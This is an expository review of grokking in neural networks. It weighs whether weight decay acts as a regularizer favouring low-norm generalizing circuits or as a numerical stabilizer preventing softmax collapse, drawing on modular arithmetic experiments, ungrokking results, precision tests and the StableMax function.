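# Weight decay in grokking: regularizer or numerical stabilizer

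## Grokking, weight decay and the two explanations

Grokking is when a neural network fits its training examples early but becomes accurate on held-out test examples only much later. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps that lower a measure of error called the loss. Test accuracy usually rises along with training accuracy and levels off at about the same time. In grokking, test accuracy stays near chance for thousands of steps after training accuracy reaches 100%, then climbs to nearly 100% too. The number of steps in between is called the grokking delay.

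Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the effect in *Grokking*. They also reported that weight decay, a routine part of training that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, helped their networks generalize more than anything else they tried. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) criticize the usual explanation but still call weight decay the most reliable way to induce grokking.

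There are two explanations for why weight decay works. On the regularizer account, weight decay favours a solution that generalizes because that solution needs smaller weights than memorizing does. On the stabilizer account, weight decay keeps the network's raw output scores from growing without limit. That growth would slow learning and, on a computer with finite precision, stop it.

Neither account is a full theory of grokking. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Leon (2026) reviews about a dozen other proposals, including delayed feature learning and phase transitions, and finds that nobody has unified them. Leon suspects that some of them describe the same process at different levels, which may also be true of the two accounts of weight decay.

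### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence comes from modular addition, which works like addition on a clock face. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to P − 1 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by P. With P = 113 there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs, so an experimenter can train on a random fraction of them and test on all the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 7 comes after 6.

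Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, ran a version that several later papers copy. They trained a single-layer transformer (the architecture behind language models) on 30% of the pairs (about 3,830 questions) for 40,000 epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training set, which here is also one step because they used the whole set for every update. In all five runs, the model had memorized the training pairs by about epoch 1,400, but test accuracy approached 100% only after around 10,000 epochs.

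The delay depends heavily on how much data the network gets, and people who study grokking choose settings that produce it. At 10% or 20% of the pairs, Nanda and colleagues saw no generalization within 40,000 epochs. Between 30% and 50% the networks grokked, more slowly with less data, and at 60% or more they generalized at once. Changing P while keeping the fraction at 30% has a similar effect. With P = 401 the training set grows to about 48,000 pairs, and the network generalized immediately at every strength of weight decay they tried. With P = 53 it shrinks to about 840 pairs, and the networks generalized only when the experimenters made weight decay five times stronger than usual.

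Inside the window, weight decay strongly affects whether and how fast a network groks. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking in their setup without weight decay or another form of regularization, such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They state that stronger decay makes grokking faster, but the epoch counts they print beside that statement show the opposite, 3,000 for the weak setting and 20,000 for the strong one, and look transposed. Leon summarizes a 2026 study by Manir and Rupa in which too much decay kept the network from forming the representation it needed to generalize.

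### What the first paper found

Power and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on a dozen such operation tables. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of the equations in the training set. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy took nearly a million steps to get there, and barely moved before step 100,000.

That run used no weight decay. Power and colleagues note in an appendix that they switched it off and extended the training budget for this experiment, to show how late generalization can begin. So neither explanation, in its simple form, covers the most famous example of grokking. If decay selects the generalizing solution, something else must have selected it here. If decay keeps growing outputs from ending the learning, it is odd that the network was still learning after several hundred thousand steps.

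Power and colleagues compared training methods on a harder table, the composition of rearrangements of five objects, with a budget of 100,000 steps. Weight decay had by far the largest effect, more than halving the number of training examples needed compared with most other interventions. Some generalization still occurred with neither weight decay nor added noise, provided the training set covered a high percentage of the table. Pulling the weights back towards their random starting values instead of towards zero also helped, but less. They concluded that a preference for small weights explains part of the benefit but not all of it, which still seems a fair summary of the problem.

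### Cross-entropy, and why the outputs keep growing

For each question modulo 113, the network produces 113 raw scores, one per possible answer. These are the logits, written z. The softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

q_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The cross-entropy loss on an example is −log q_t, where t is the correct answer, and training lowers the average of this over the training set. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, write the same loss in terms of the margin m, the correct logit minus the log-sum-exp of all the others:

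m = z_t − log Σ_{j≠t} exp(z_j)

loss = log(1 + exp(−m))

This loss is positive at every finite margin, so it can always be reduced further. Once the correct logit is the largest on every training example, an easy way to reduce it is to multiply all the logits by the same number greater than 1. For example, if three possible answers have logits 2, 0 and 0, with the first correct, the loss is 0.24. Doubling the logits reduces it to 0.036, and multiplying the original logits by ten reduces it to about 4 × 10⁻⁹, but the network's answer doesn't change. Prieto and colleagues call this naïve loss minimization.

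A network usually scales its logits by scaling its weights. The standard measure of the weights' overall size is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. In a network with L layers, ReLU activations and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by c multiplies every logit by c to the power L. With three layers, making the weights 10% larger makes the logits 33% larger. The weight norm and logit scale therefore tend to rise and fall together, which is the main reason the two explanations are so hard to tell apart.

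### Two forms of weight decay

The older way to keep weights small is to add a penalty to the loss. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, set the problem up this way, with a total loss equal to the cross-entropy plus a constant times half the squared weight norm. This is the L2 penalty. Its gradient is proportional to the weights θ themselves, so under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, penalty strength λ′ and loss gradient g, each step becomes

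θ ← θ − η(g + λ′θ) = (1 − ηλ′)θ − ηg

and the penalty amounts to shrinking every weight by the fraction ηλ′ before applying the ordinary update.

Most grokking experiments use the optimizer Adam instead, and there the equivalence fails. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A penalty that enters through the gradient goes through the same division, so weights with large gradients feel less of it. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that for optimizers of this kind no L2 coefficient reproduces true weight decay, and proposed applying the shrinkage separately. Their version is AdamW. In the form that Barron and colleagues use, its update is

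θ ← θ − η( a / (√v + ε) + λθ )

Here a is the running average of the gradient (most papers write m̂) and v is the running average of its square, both corrected for starting at zero. The small constant ε, typically 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero.

Loshchilov and Hutter did not multiply λ by the learning rate, so under their convention the grokking literature's usual λ = 1 would erase the weights in one step. Under the convention above, with η = 0.001, it removes 0.1% per step. This is still strong decay, since *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical λ for large language models. Without a loss gradient to maintain it, a weight would halve in about 700 steps and shrink by a factor of more than 20,000 by step 10,000. The gradient is therefore maintaining whatever weights a network still has when it groks.

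Late in training, the loss and its gradient are tiny, so plain gradient descent would barely move the weights. Adam divides the gradient by its own typical size, so the steps stay close to full length until the gradient shrinks to near ε. The logits can therefore keep growing long after this has any practical benefit.

### Three claims

The two accounts contain three separate claims about what weight decay does:

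- **(a) Selection.** It favours a generalizing solution that needs less weight norm than the memorizing one.
- **(b) Logit growth.** It stops the logits from growing once the network fits the training data, and this shortens the delay.
- **(c) Rounding.** It keeps the logits small enough that rounding errors do not end learning.

The selection claim is the regularizer account, and it has two main versions. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) found that when loss is plotted against weight norm, the training curve typically resembles an L and the test curve a U. A network with a large norm can therefore have low training loss and high test loss, and it generalizes when its norm falls into the bottom of the U. Varma and colleagues emphasize circuit efficiency. They propose that the generalizing part of the network produces larger logits from the same norm, so decay gradually shifts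 weight towards it.

Varma and colleagues call their reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation, because networks sometimes grok without it. They suggest that gradient descent has some other built-in bias that favours the same solution but acts more slowly. This is a reasonable guess, but it makes the selection claim harder to refute with experiments that only turn weight decay off.

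The other two claims make up the stabilizer account. Both come from Prieto and colleagues, who see the first as leading to the second. The first is that after the network fits its training set, the gradient points largely towards bigger logits, which delays generalization. The second is that, if nothing intervenes, the logits grow so large that the softmax calculation breaks down, which they call softmax collapse, and learning stops.

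The claim about logit growth can be true even in exact arithmetic, where there is no rounding. Barron and colleagues give the exact gradient on the correct logit as −exp(−m)/(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the margin. This is about −2 × 10⁻⁹ at a margin of 20 and never reaches zero, so learning would not stop on a machine with perfect precision. Growing logits could still cause a delay on such a machine, because each update would mostly scale the logits and only slightly change what the network computes.

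Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so in the earlier example with logits at 20, 0 and 0, the computer stores the sum of 1 and 4 × 10⁻⁹ as 1. The loss and the gradient on the correct logit are then exactly zero. According to Barron and colleagues, this happens above a margin of about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 36.7 in 64-bit. An experimenter can therefore use 64-bit arithmetic to remove the rounding problem without changing how the logits grow.

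All three claims could be true at once. Weight decay might prevent rounding problems early in training and then, over thousands of steps, move the network to a solution with a smaller weight norm. Observing that the norm falls as test accuracy rises does not distinguish the claims, because smaller weights usually also mean smaller logits and fewer rounding problems. Changing one quantity while holding the others fixed can help distinguish them.

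### What each claim predicts

The table lists the predictions of each claim, assuming that claim fully explains what weight decay does. Proponents made some of these predictions themselves, and the rest follow from the claims as stated above.

| Intervention | (a) Selection | (b) Logit growth | (c) Rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove rounding error, with no weight decay | No grokking, unless some other bias favours the low-norm solution | Logits still grow, so generalization still comes late | Grokking happens without weight decay |
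| Hold the weight norm fixed at a chosen value | Longer delay at higher norms, because of the norm itself | Longer delay at higher norms, because the logits are larger | No effect unless the margins pass the rounding threshold |
| Change the logit scale at a fixed norm | Little change: the norm and the ranking of solutions are the same | Smaller logits give a shorter delay | No effect unless the margins cross the rounding threshold |
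| Switch from cross-entropy to squared error | Weight decay and the norm matter much as before | Weight decay matters far less, since oversized outputs raise the loss | No softmax to break down, so no need for weight decay |
| Shrink the training set after grokking, with weight decay on | Below a critical size, test accuracy collapses, to a level that does not depend on λ | No reason for test accuracy to fall | No reason for test accuracy to fall |

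Holding the norm fixed does little to separate selection from logit growth, since a higher norm should lengthen the delay under either explanation. To distinguish them, Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, designed the intervention in the row below, which divides the logits by a constant, called a temperature, before computing the loss. Because the temperature is not a weight, changing it changes the logit scale while the norm stays fixed.

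The prediction about squared error comes from Prieto and colleagues. Squared error gives each output a fixed target, and overshooting it increases the loss, so scaling up the outputs stops reducing the loss almost at once.

The last row, the boldest prediction in the table, comes from Varma and colleagues. Memorizing requires more parameter norm with every extra example, while a general rule requires the same norm however many examples it covers. On a small enough training set, memorizing should therefore require less norm than the rule, and a network that has already learned the rule should lose it when trained on such a set. The critical size depends on which solution requires less norm, not on the strength of weight decay, so λ should not affect final test accuracy. The stabilizer account gives no reason to expect any of this. If the network did lose the rule, that account could still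 be right about logits and rounding, but weight decay would have to be doing more than stabilizing.

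## Memorizing and generalizing circuits in modular addition

Varma and colleagues give the most developed version of the regularizer account. They describe a network as a collection of circuits, where a circuit is any internal mechanism that turns an input into logits. The network adds the circuits' logits together, and training can strengthen one circuit while weakening another. For modular addition, they assume that only two kinds matter: circuits that memorize the training pairs and circuits that compute the sum.

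On their account, a network groks when three conditions hold:

1. Both kinds of circuit can fit the training set, but only one kind generalizes.
2. The generalizing circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces the same logits from a smaller weight norm.
3. Training builds the generalizing circuit more slowly. Otherwise test accuracy would rise along with training accuracy, and there would be no delay.

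### The circuit that generalizes

The generalizing circuit is not hypothetical, because Nanda and colleagues took a grokked network apart and found it. The network treats each number as a position on a circle. It converts the inputs a and b into sines and cosines at a few frequencies k, then uses trigonometric identities to combine them into the sine and cosine for a + b. The output layer gives each candidate answer c a logit roughly equal to a weighted sum of terms of the form

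cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P)

At the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of P, so every cosine equals 1. At a wrong answer, some of them are smaller. With only one frequency, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the right one. For example, with P = 113 and k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At k = 35 the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two cosines clearly separates it from the right answer. The paper's main network used five frequencies.

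Removing those five frequencies from the logits left the network no better than guessing. Keeping only those frequencies cut the loss by 70%, so the rest of the logits' content was slightly harmful. Every network in the study that was trained with weight decay and generalized used a variant of the same method.

### How weight decay moves norm between circuits

Once a network fits its training set, cross-entropy pushes the logits up and weight decay shrinks the weights, until the two effects balance. A more efficient circuit produces larger logits for the same weight norm, so it ends up stronger at the balance point.

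Varma and colleagues turn this into a small model. Let P_G and P_M be the norms that the generalizing and memorizing circuits need to produce a logit of 1. To produce a logit of w, a circuit needs w^(1/κ) times that norm. Here κ plays the part of the number of layers, which determines how fast the logits grow with the weights. The weight decay penalty is then proportional to

w_G^(2/κ) P_G² + w_M^(2/κ) P_M²

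The model assumes that both circuits give the same logits on the training examples, so the cross-entropy depends only on the total, w_G + w_M. In their main simulation P_G = 1, P_M = 2 and κ = 1.2. Suppose that training has pushed the total to 9. The network could get there in several ways:

| Logit from memorizing | Logit from generalizing | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 156 |
| 0 | 9 | 39 |
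| 1 | 8 | 36 |

Training cross-entropy is the same in every row, but a network that only memorizes can cut its weight decay penalty by about three quarters if it shifts to generalizing. In this model, the memorizing circuit gives confident wrong answers on test questions, and the same shift raises test accuracy from zero to 100%.

The mixture has a slightly lower weight decay penalty than the generalizing circuit alone because, when κ is below 2, the first small contribution from any circuit adds almost nothing to the penalty. Varma and colleagues prove that the split with the lowest penalty gives each circuit a share proportional to its P raised to the power −2κ/(2 − κ). That power is −3 here, which gives the 8 to 1 ratio in the table. When κ is 2 or more, the split with the lowest penalty uses only the most efficient circuit.

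Varma and colleagues then trained the model by gradient descent, with a starting value that made the generalizing circuit grow slowly. Test loss stayed high at first. The generalizing circuit began to grow noticeably only by about step 2,500, and then it replaced the memorizing one. When they raised P_G to 4, which made the generalizing circuit less efficient than the memorizing one, the generalizing circuit never grew. When they let both circuits grow at the same speed, test loss fell immediately. So the three conditions are enough to produce grokking in a model built around them. Varma and colleagues don't claim that the simulation shows whether real networks meet these conditions.

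The model also differs from the experiments in that it uses gradient descent with an L2 penalty, while the real networks use AdamW. A commenter on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, an earlier write-up of the project by Nanda and colleagues, ran into this problem. The commenter considered a linear model that can fit 100 examples either by memorizing them with 100 separate weights of 1 or by using a single shared weight of 1. The memorizing solution has ten times the norm, so the commenter first argued that weight decay would eventually move AdamW to the shared weight.

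The reader later withdrew the argument. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its typical size, which removes the advantage of the shared weight. With full batches, which Nanda et al. and Varma et al. both use, AdamW treated all 101 weights alike. AdamW may therefore not find a solution just because it has a lower weight norm, and the efficiency explanation needs support from experiments on real networks.

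### Why memorizing costs more as the data grow

In the model, P_G stays constant as the training set grows, but P_M should rise because a memorizing network has to store every new example. The two are equal at what Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. A network trained with weight decay should eventually grok if its training set is much larger than this and go on memorizing if it is much smaller.

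To test the claim about how much norm each circuit needs, they trained networks that contained only one kind of circuit. To get memorizing networks, they gave the training pairs random labels, which leaves no rule to learn. To get generalizing networks, they used large training sets and checked that the trigonometric pattern accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. They then varied the number of examples, the strength of weight decay and the random seed. To produce a given logit, the memorizing networks needed more norm as the number of examples rose, while the generalizing networks needed about the same amount.

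This is fairly direct evidence for the efficiency claim, because it compares norms and logits without relying on when test accuracy rises. The exact crossover is less certain. Random labels probably make memorizing look less efficient than it is, because they prevent the network from storing a + b and b + a as one fact, as it could with real sums. The results also varied a lot between seeds, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than the generalizing ones.

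### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

Varma and colleagues use the term "ungrokking" for a grokked network losing the rule when it is trained further on a dataset below the critical size. To test for it, they first trained networks on all the pairs modulo 113, which gave perfect accuracy. They then continued training on small subsets of seven sizes, from 390 to 1,494 pairs, with ten seeds for each size. On the smallest subsets, test accuracy fell to near zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed at 100%. With around 800 to 1,000 pairs, some runs ended with a test accuracy of about 70%.

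Repeating the experiment at a range of decay strengths gave almost the same curve of final accuracy against subset size each time. Many networks trained on other modular arithmetic and permutation tasks also ungrokked, and for most tasks the threshold again didn't depend on the strength of decay.

The stabilizer account doesn't predict any of this. Scaling up the logits leaves the largest one largest, so logit growth can't turn right answers into wrong ones. Softmax collapse would stop the network from learning, which would preserve the rule. Weight decay was also on throughout, so under the stabilizer account it should have prevented both problems.

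The networks had already trained on every pair in the subset, and the rule still gave the right answer for all of them. This makes it hard for a defender of that account to attribute the result to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose an old skill when they train on something new. Forgetting also gives no particular reason to expect a sharp threshold in the number of examples. Ungrokking is the best evidence for the selection claim, at least for networks trained with weight decay. The natural control is to repeat the experiment at λ = 0, where a network should keep the rule or lose it much more slowly if the selection claim is right.

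Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might settle on a mixture of them, with test accuracy rising late and only to a middling level. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks from scratch, ten at each of 20 sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six clearly semi-grokked, including one whose test accuracy levelled off at 83%.

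Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalized fully. One network trained on 1,532 pairs reached about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Its weight norm then dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent had found a more efficient version of the generalizing circuit.

Semi-grokking is weaker evidence than ungrokking. Varma and colleagues say their theory allows semi-grokking but does not strictly imply it, and they guess that many of the semi-grokked networks would have generalized fully with more training. The simple model also predicts a mixture of circuits only when κ is below 2. A transformer multiplies more than two weight matrices between its input and its logits, so the model, taken literally, predicts a single circuit instead of a mixture.

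The critical size depends on the weights a network has when training starts. A network that started from random weights ended at about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs, while networks that had already learned the rule ended at the same accuracy with less than half as many. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification. Training seems to push networks toward the most efficient solution, but they don't always reach it.

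One result from Nanda and colleagues also appears to conflict with a threshold that is independent of λ. Their networks for P = 53 grokked at λ = 5 but not at the usual λ = 1. They suggest that such a small training set is easy to memorize, so the network needs stronger weight decay to learn the rule. In the theory of Varma and colleagues, stronger decay should only speed up the change from memorizing to generalizing. The result and the theory are compatible if the λ = 1 networks were not trained for long enough, which is plausible because a normal run is 40,000 epochs and some semi-grokking networks needed millions.

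### The three phases of training

To see when the generalizing circuit appears, Nanda and colleagues tracked two quantities during training. Restricted loss is the loss when the logits contain only the key frequencies, so it falls as the circuit improves. Excluded loss is the training loss without those frequencies, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them. They divide their main run into three phases:

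- **Memorization, up to epoch 1,400.** Training loss and excluded loss both fall. The network fits the training pairs without using the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, although ordinary training and test loss barely change. The sum of squared weights falls smoothly.
- **Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** Test loss drops suddenly, and the sum of squared weights drops sharply.

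The network therefore builds most of the generalizing circuit before its test accuracy improves. Accuracy then rises suddenly when the network removes the memorizing circuit, whose wrong answers on the test pairs had been interfering with the generalizing circuit's output. Nanda and colleagues attribute this removal to weight decay, because the generalizing circuit solves the task with a smaller weight norm.

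The timing fits the selection claim, but a falling weight norm would usually mean smaller logits too. One run, which Varma and colleagues picked at random, reached perfect training accuracy by epoch 200. From then until epoch 1,500, its weight norm fell while the correct logits from both circuits rose. The efficiency explanation predicts this increase in logit size relative to weight norm.

That fits poorly with the claim that weight decay works by stopping logit growth, although the logits might have grown faster without it. Varma and colleagues identify the generalizing logits by their trigonometric pattern and count everything else as memorizing. They say this method tends to overstate the generalizing circuit.

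### Runs without weight decay

When Nanda and colleagues set λ to zero, their network didn't grok. Its excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the generalizing circuit hadn't formed at all. This fits the selection claim, but it also fits the stabilizer account, since softmax collapse would stop a network from learning after it had memorized its training set.

Neither Nanda and colleagues nor Varma and colleagues state the precision of their loss calculation in their appendices. Nanda and colleagues report that reducing the precision caused slingshots, sudden spikes in the loss during training, in a one-layer network, so their usual calculation must have been more precise. 64-bit is a likely candidate.

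If the experiments did use 64-bit arithmetic, the λ = 0 network could reach margins more than twice as large as in 32-bit before its loss rounded to zero. Its failure would then be hard to blame on 32-bit rounding, and weight decay must have been helping in some other way. The counterargument is that 64-bit arithmetic only postpones collapse, because logits that keep growing will eventually pass the higher threshold too. Prieto and colleagues also found setups in which higher precision was enough to produce grokking without regularization, so the failure at λ = 0 isn't universal.

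The other regularizers that Nanda and colleagues tried don't settle the matter. Dropout produced grokking in all three seeds at rates of 0.2 and 0.5. It doesn't directly penalize the weight norm, but it keeps disturbing the network's outputs, so it could be favouring the general rule or keeping the training loss from vanishing. An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, never produced grokking. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it concentrates the computation in too few neurons for the trigonometric method. But the coefficients they used, 1, 10 and 100, may have been too large for the networks to learn much.

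Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, compared several decay strengths. The study trained two-layer transformers to do addition and multiplication modulo 97 at the same time, with half of the pairs in the training set and three seeds at each strength. The table gives the average step at which test accuracy on addition reached 90%, and that step multiplied by λ.

| λ | Steps | λ × steps |
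|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 13,333 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 8,134 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 | 8,540 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 | 9,033 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 | 9,797 |
| 0 | never | |

Networks trained on a third task, x² + y², also grokked at every positive λ but not at λ = 0. Xu trained the λ = 0 networks for 50,000 to 250,000 steps.

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, found a similar dependence on weight decay at higher strengths. They trained their networks only on modular addition, and raising λ from 1 to 2 cut the average time to 99% test accuracy from 3,398 steps to 1,528.

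Between λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1 in Xu's table, the number of steps is close to inversely proportional to λ. The selection claim explains this easily, because weight decay removes unneeded weights at a rate proportional to λ. The claim about logit growth can also explain it, if weaker decay lets the logits settle at a larger size. The pattern is harder to reconcile with the claim that weight decay only prevents rounding errors. If that were true, any decay strong enough to prevent collapse should work about equally well, but here the delay grows sixfold while every network still groks.

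These numbers also bear on grokking without weight decay, the main weakness Varma and colleagues acknowledge. They propose a second bias and suggest that the speed of the change depends on the sum of this bias and weight decay. If so, the second bias should matter most when decay is weak, and λ × steps should fall as λ approaches zero. In Xu's networks this product rises slightly, so there is no sign of a second bias.

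A weak effect similar to weight decay could still have gone unnoticed. If it were equivalent to a λ of 0.03, a network trained without weight decay would need roughly 300,000 steps to grok, more than Xu allowed. The division network that Power and colleagues trained without weight decay needed nearly a million steps.

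## Raising precision and replacing the softmax

Small networks trained on modular arithmetic without weight decay usually never generalize, though there are exceptions like the division network. If the rounding claim is right, anything that prevents the rounding errors should be able to replace weight decay. To prevent them, Prieto and colleagues tried computing the softmax with more digits and, separately, replacing it with a function that grows more slowly.

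### How rounding wipes out the loss

Software normally computes a softmax by first subtracting the largest logit from every logit. This doesn't change the probabilities, and it stops the exponentials from getting too large to store. When the network is confident and correct, the largest logit belongs to the correct answer, and the rest of the calculation goes like this:

1. The correct logit is now 0, so its exponential is 1.
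2. The other logits are now large negative numbers. Their exponentials add up to e^(−m), where m is the margin.
3. The computer adds the two and gets 1 + e^(−m). If e^(−m) is small enough, the result rounds to exactly 1.
4. The correct answer then has a probability of exactly 1. Its loss is −log 1 = 0, and the gradient on its logit, which equals the probability minus 1, is also 0.

How small is small enough depends on p, the number of significant binary digits in the format. Just above 1, the numbers that the computer can store are 2^(−(p−1)) apart. It rounds to the nearest one, so anything up to half that gap, or 2^(−p), disappears when the computer adds it to 1. The exponential e^(−m) falls to 2^(−p) when

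m = p ln 2

| Format | p | Margin at which collapse starts | True loss at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 8 | 5.5 | 0.004 |
| float16 | 11 | 7.6 | 0.0005 |
| float32 | 24 | 16.6 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| float64 | 53 | 36.7 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Both bf16 and float16 take up 16 bits, but bf16 spends more of them on range and fewer on digits. (Prieto and colleagues put the float32 cutoff at 2⁻²³ instead of 2⁻²⁴, which ignores rounding to the nearest number and would give a margin of 15.9. Nothing in their experiments depends on the difference.)

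Barron and colleagues use the logits 9, −9 and −9 as an example, with the first answer correct. The margin is 9 − log(2e⁻⁹), or about 17.3, which is just past the float32 threshold. The gradients work out as follows:

| | Correct answer | Each wrong answer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | −3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Computed in float32 | 0 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

Adam can turn a gradient as small as 3 × 10⁻⁸ into a useful step, but not a gradient of exactly zero.

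The wrong answers keep their gradients because the computer never has to add those numbers to 1. In float32, these gradients stay nonzero until the margin reaches about 88. After collapse, the network therefore keeps training on a distorted gradient, which still pushes the wrong answers down but no longer pushes the right answer up. According to Liu, Cao and colleagues, in *Grokking or Glitching?*, this imbalance makes the weights of the output layer drift steadily in one direction. Prieto and colleagues claim more narrowly that losing the gradient on the correct answer is enough to prevent grokking.

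### Changing only the precision

For the main precision test, Prieto and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on addition modulo 113, using AdamW with λ = 0. They trained on 40%, 60% or 70% of the pairs (roughly 5,100, 7,700 or 8,900 examples) and used the whole training set for every step. They computed the softmax in float16, float32 or float64, and counted how many training examples had collapsed at every epoch.

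When networks trained on 60% or 70% of the pairs, test accuracy started to rise without weight decay, then stopped when collapse set in. Collapse came earliest in float16 and latest in float64, and networks with more precision reached higher test accuracy before they stopped improving. With 40% of the pairs, test accuracy stayed at chance in all three formats for the full 20,000 epochs.

The results at 60% and 70% are good evidence for the rounding claim, because changing the precision leaves the loss function, the data and the optimizer unchanged. In exact arithmetic the three runs would be identical, so any systematic difference between them has to come from rounding. The effects of the paper's other interventions are harder to attribute to rounding alone.

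The effect doesn't depend on Adam either. Prieto and colleagues repeated the test with ordinary gradient descent for 50,000 epochs, dividing the learning rate by the size of the gradient at each step, and collapse again ended the progress. They adjusted the learning rate to avoid another rounding error, in which an update is so small that subtracting it from a weight leaves the weight unchanged. In a long run on 30% of the pairs, the share of updates lost this way grew substantially as the gradient shrank. A more precise softmax doesn't prevent this, because the rounding happens when the weights are updated.

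Prieto and colleagues found that a simple rewrite of PyTorch's log-softmax function let networks keep learning after their loss had reached exactly zero, and it beat the official version on grokking tasks. They attributed this to a quirk in how PyTorch computes gradients. Learning still stopped eventually. This is probably a concern when comparing grokking results at λ = 0 from different laboratories, because two networks with the same nominal precision might stop learning at different points if their software differs.

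### Removing the gradient by hand

Collapse and the end of progress could still coincide without one causing the other. To check, Prieto and colleagues took a network that was generalizing in float64 and removed the correct-class gradient by multiplying the correct answer's logit by 0 at every step from epoch 6,000 onwards. Test accuracy stopped rising, while an untouched copy of the network went on to generalize.

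This shows that a network can't keep generalizing without a gradient on the correct answers. But the intervention is only a crude copy of collapse, because multiplying the correct logit by 0 also changes the probabilities of all the other answers. In the earlier example, it turns the logits 9, −9 and −9 into 0, −9 and −9, which raises the gradient on each wrong answer about 8,000-fold, from 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. The intervention also affects every training example, whereas real collapse begins with the most confident examples and doesn't affect the others. A closer copy would compute the gradient on the correct answer and then set it to zero, for the same share of examples that collapse in float32.

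### Where float64 isn't enough

The 40% setting matters most for weight decay because it is much closer to the usual grokking experiment, and float64 fails there. Prieto and colleagues say that collapse happens before the network has learned anything useful, and that nobody can raise precision indefinitely.

This is plausible because moving from float32 to float64 raises the threshold by a factor of only 2.2. If this network has no bias terms, making the weights in all three layers about 30% larger would scale the logits by the same factor of 2.2.

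Smaller training sets make the loss of gradient worse because they are easier to memorize, so the network becomes overconfident sooner. Prieto and colleagues tested this by making memorization harder. They normally represented each number by 113 digits, all zero except for a single 1. When they gave each number a random string of 14 binary digits, the network generalized without regularization, and its test accuracy rose together with its training accuracy. So the network seems to need to learn the rule before its gradient vanishes, and the choice of input determines how far memorization gets ahead of learning the rule.

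The float64 run might have failed for other reasons, such as Adam's ε, which shrinks the steps once the gradient is small enough. Prieto and colleagues found that this sometimes stopped grokking before collapse did. Barron and colleagues show that with the common setting of ε = 10⁻⁸, the steps start to shrink at a margin of around 18, only halfway to the float64 threshold. The weights might therefore barely change even while the float64 gradient is still accurate.

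The other two claims about weight decay also predict that raising precision will fail, because it neither slows the growth of the logits nor favours a low-norm solution.

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained at λ = 0 may be a second case in which float64 failed. Barron and colleagues list that study, along with the one by Varma and colleagues, among those that used float64 to reduce rounding problems, but float64 may not have been used in the λ = 0 runs.

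Truong found a case in which higher precision made things worse. Truong trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 59 and rescaled its weights after every step to hold their norm at a chosen value. The table gives the median grokking times at two norms, each stated relative to the norm at which an ordinary run groks.

| Weight norm | Collapsed examples in float32 | Steps in float32 | Steps in float64 |
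|---|---|---|---|
| 15% higher | 0% | 12,750 | 12,160 |
| 25% higher | 31% | 25,400 | more than 60,000 |

At the lower norm, there was no collapse and precision made almost no difference, as expected. At the higher norm, nearly a third of the examples collapsed in float32, yet that network grokked and the float64 network didn't. Truong treats the float32 result as spurious and excludes it from the main analysis.

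That is sensible if the aim is to measure the effect of the norm, but the result counts against the claim that collapse prevents grokking. The distorted gradient may have moved the network out of a region where it was stuck. Prieto and colleagues suggest something similar for slingshots, which can help a network generalize without weight decay. Truong's setup is unusual because the rescaling stops the weights from growing, and the experiment covers only one modulus. Still, rounding errors seem able to either stop learning or help it, depending on what else is holding the network back.

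### StableMax

Prieto and colleagues' second approach was to get rid of the exponentials. Their replacement, StableMax, turns each logit x into a positive score

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0

s(x) = 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

and then divides each score by the total, as the softmax does. The loss is still minus the log of the correct answer's probability. The score grows in a straight line for positive logits and shrinks slowly for negative ones, so the terms in the sum stay much closer together in size.

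The network grokked in the 40% setting where float64 had failed, again with λ = 0. The same kind of network also grokked on multiplication modulo 113 and on sparse parity. In sparse parity, the input is 40 binary digits, and the network must output whether the number of 1s among three particular digits is odd or even, without being given their positions.

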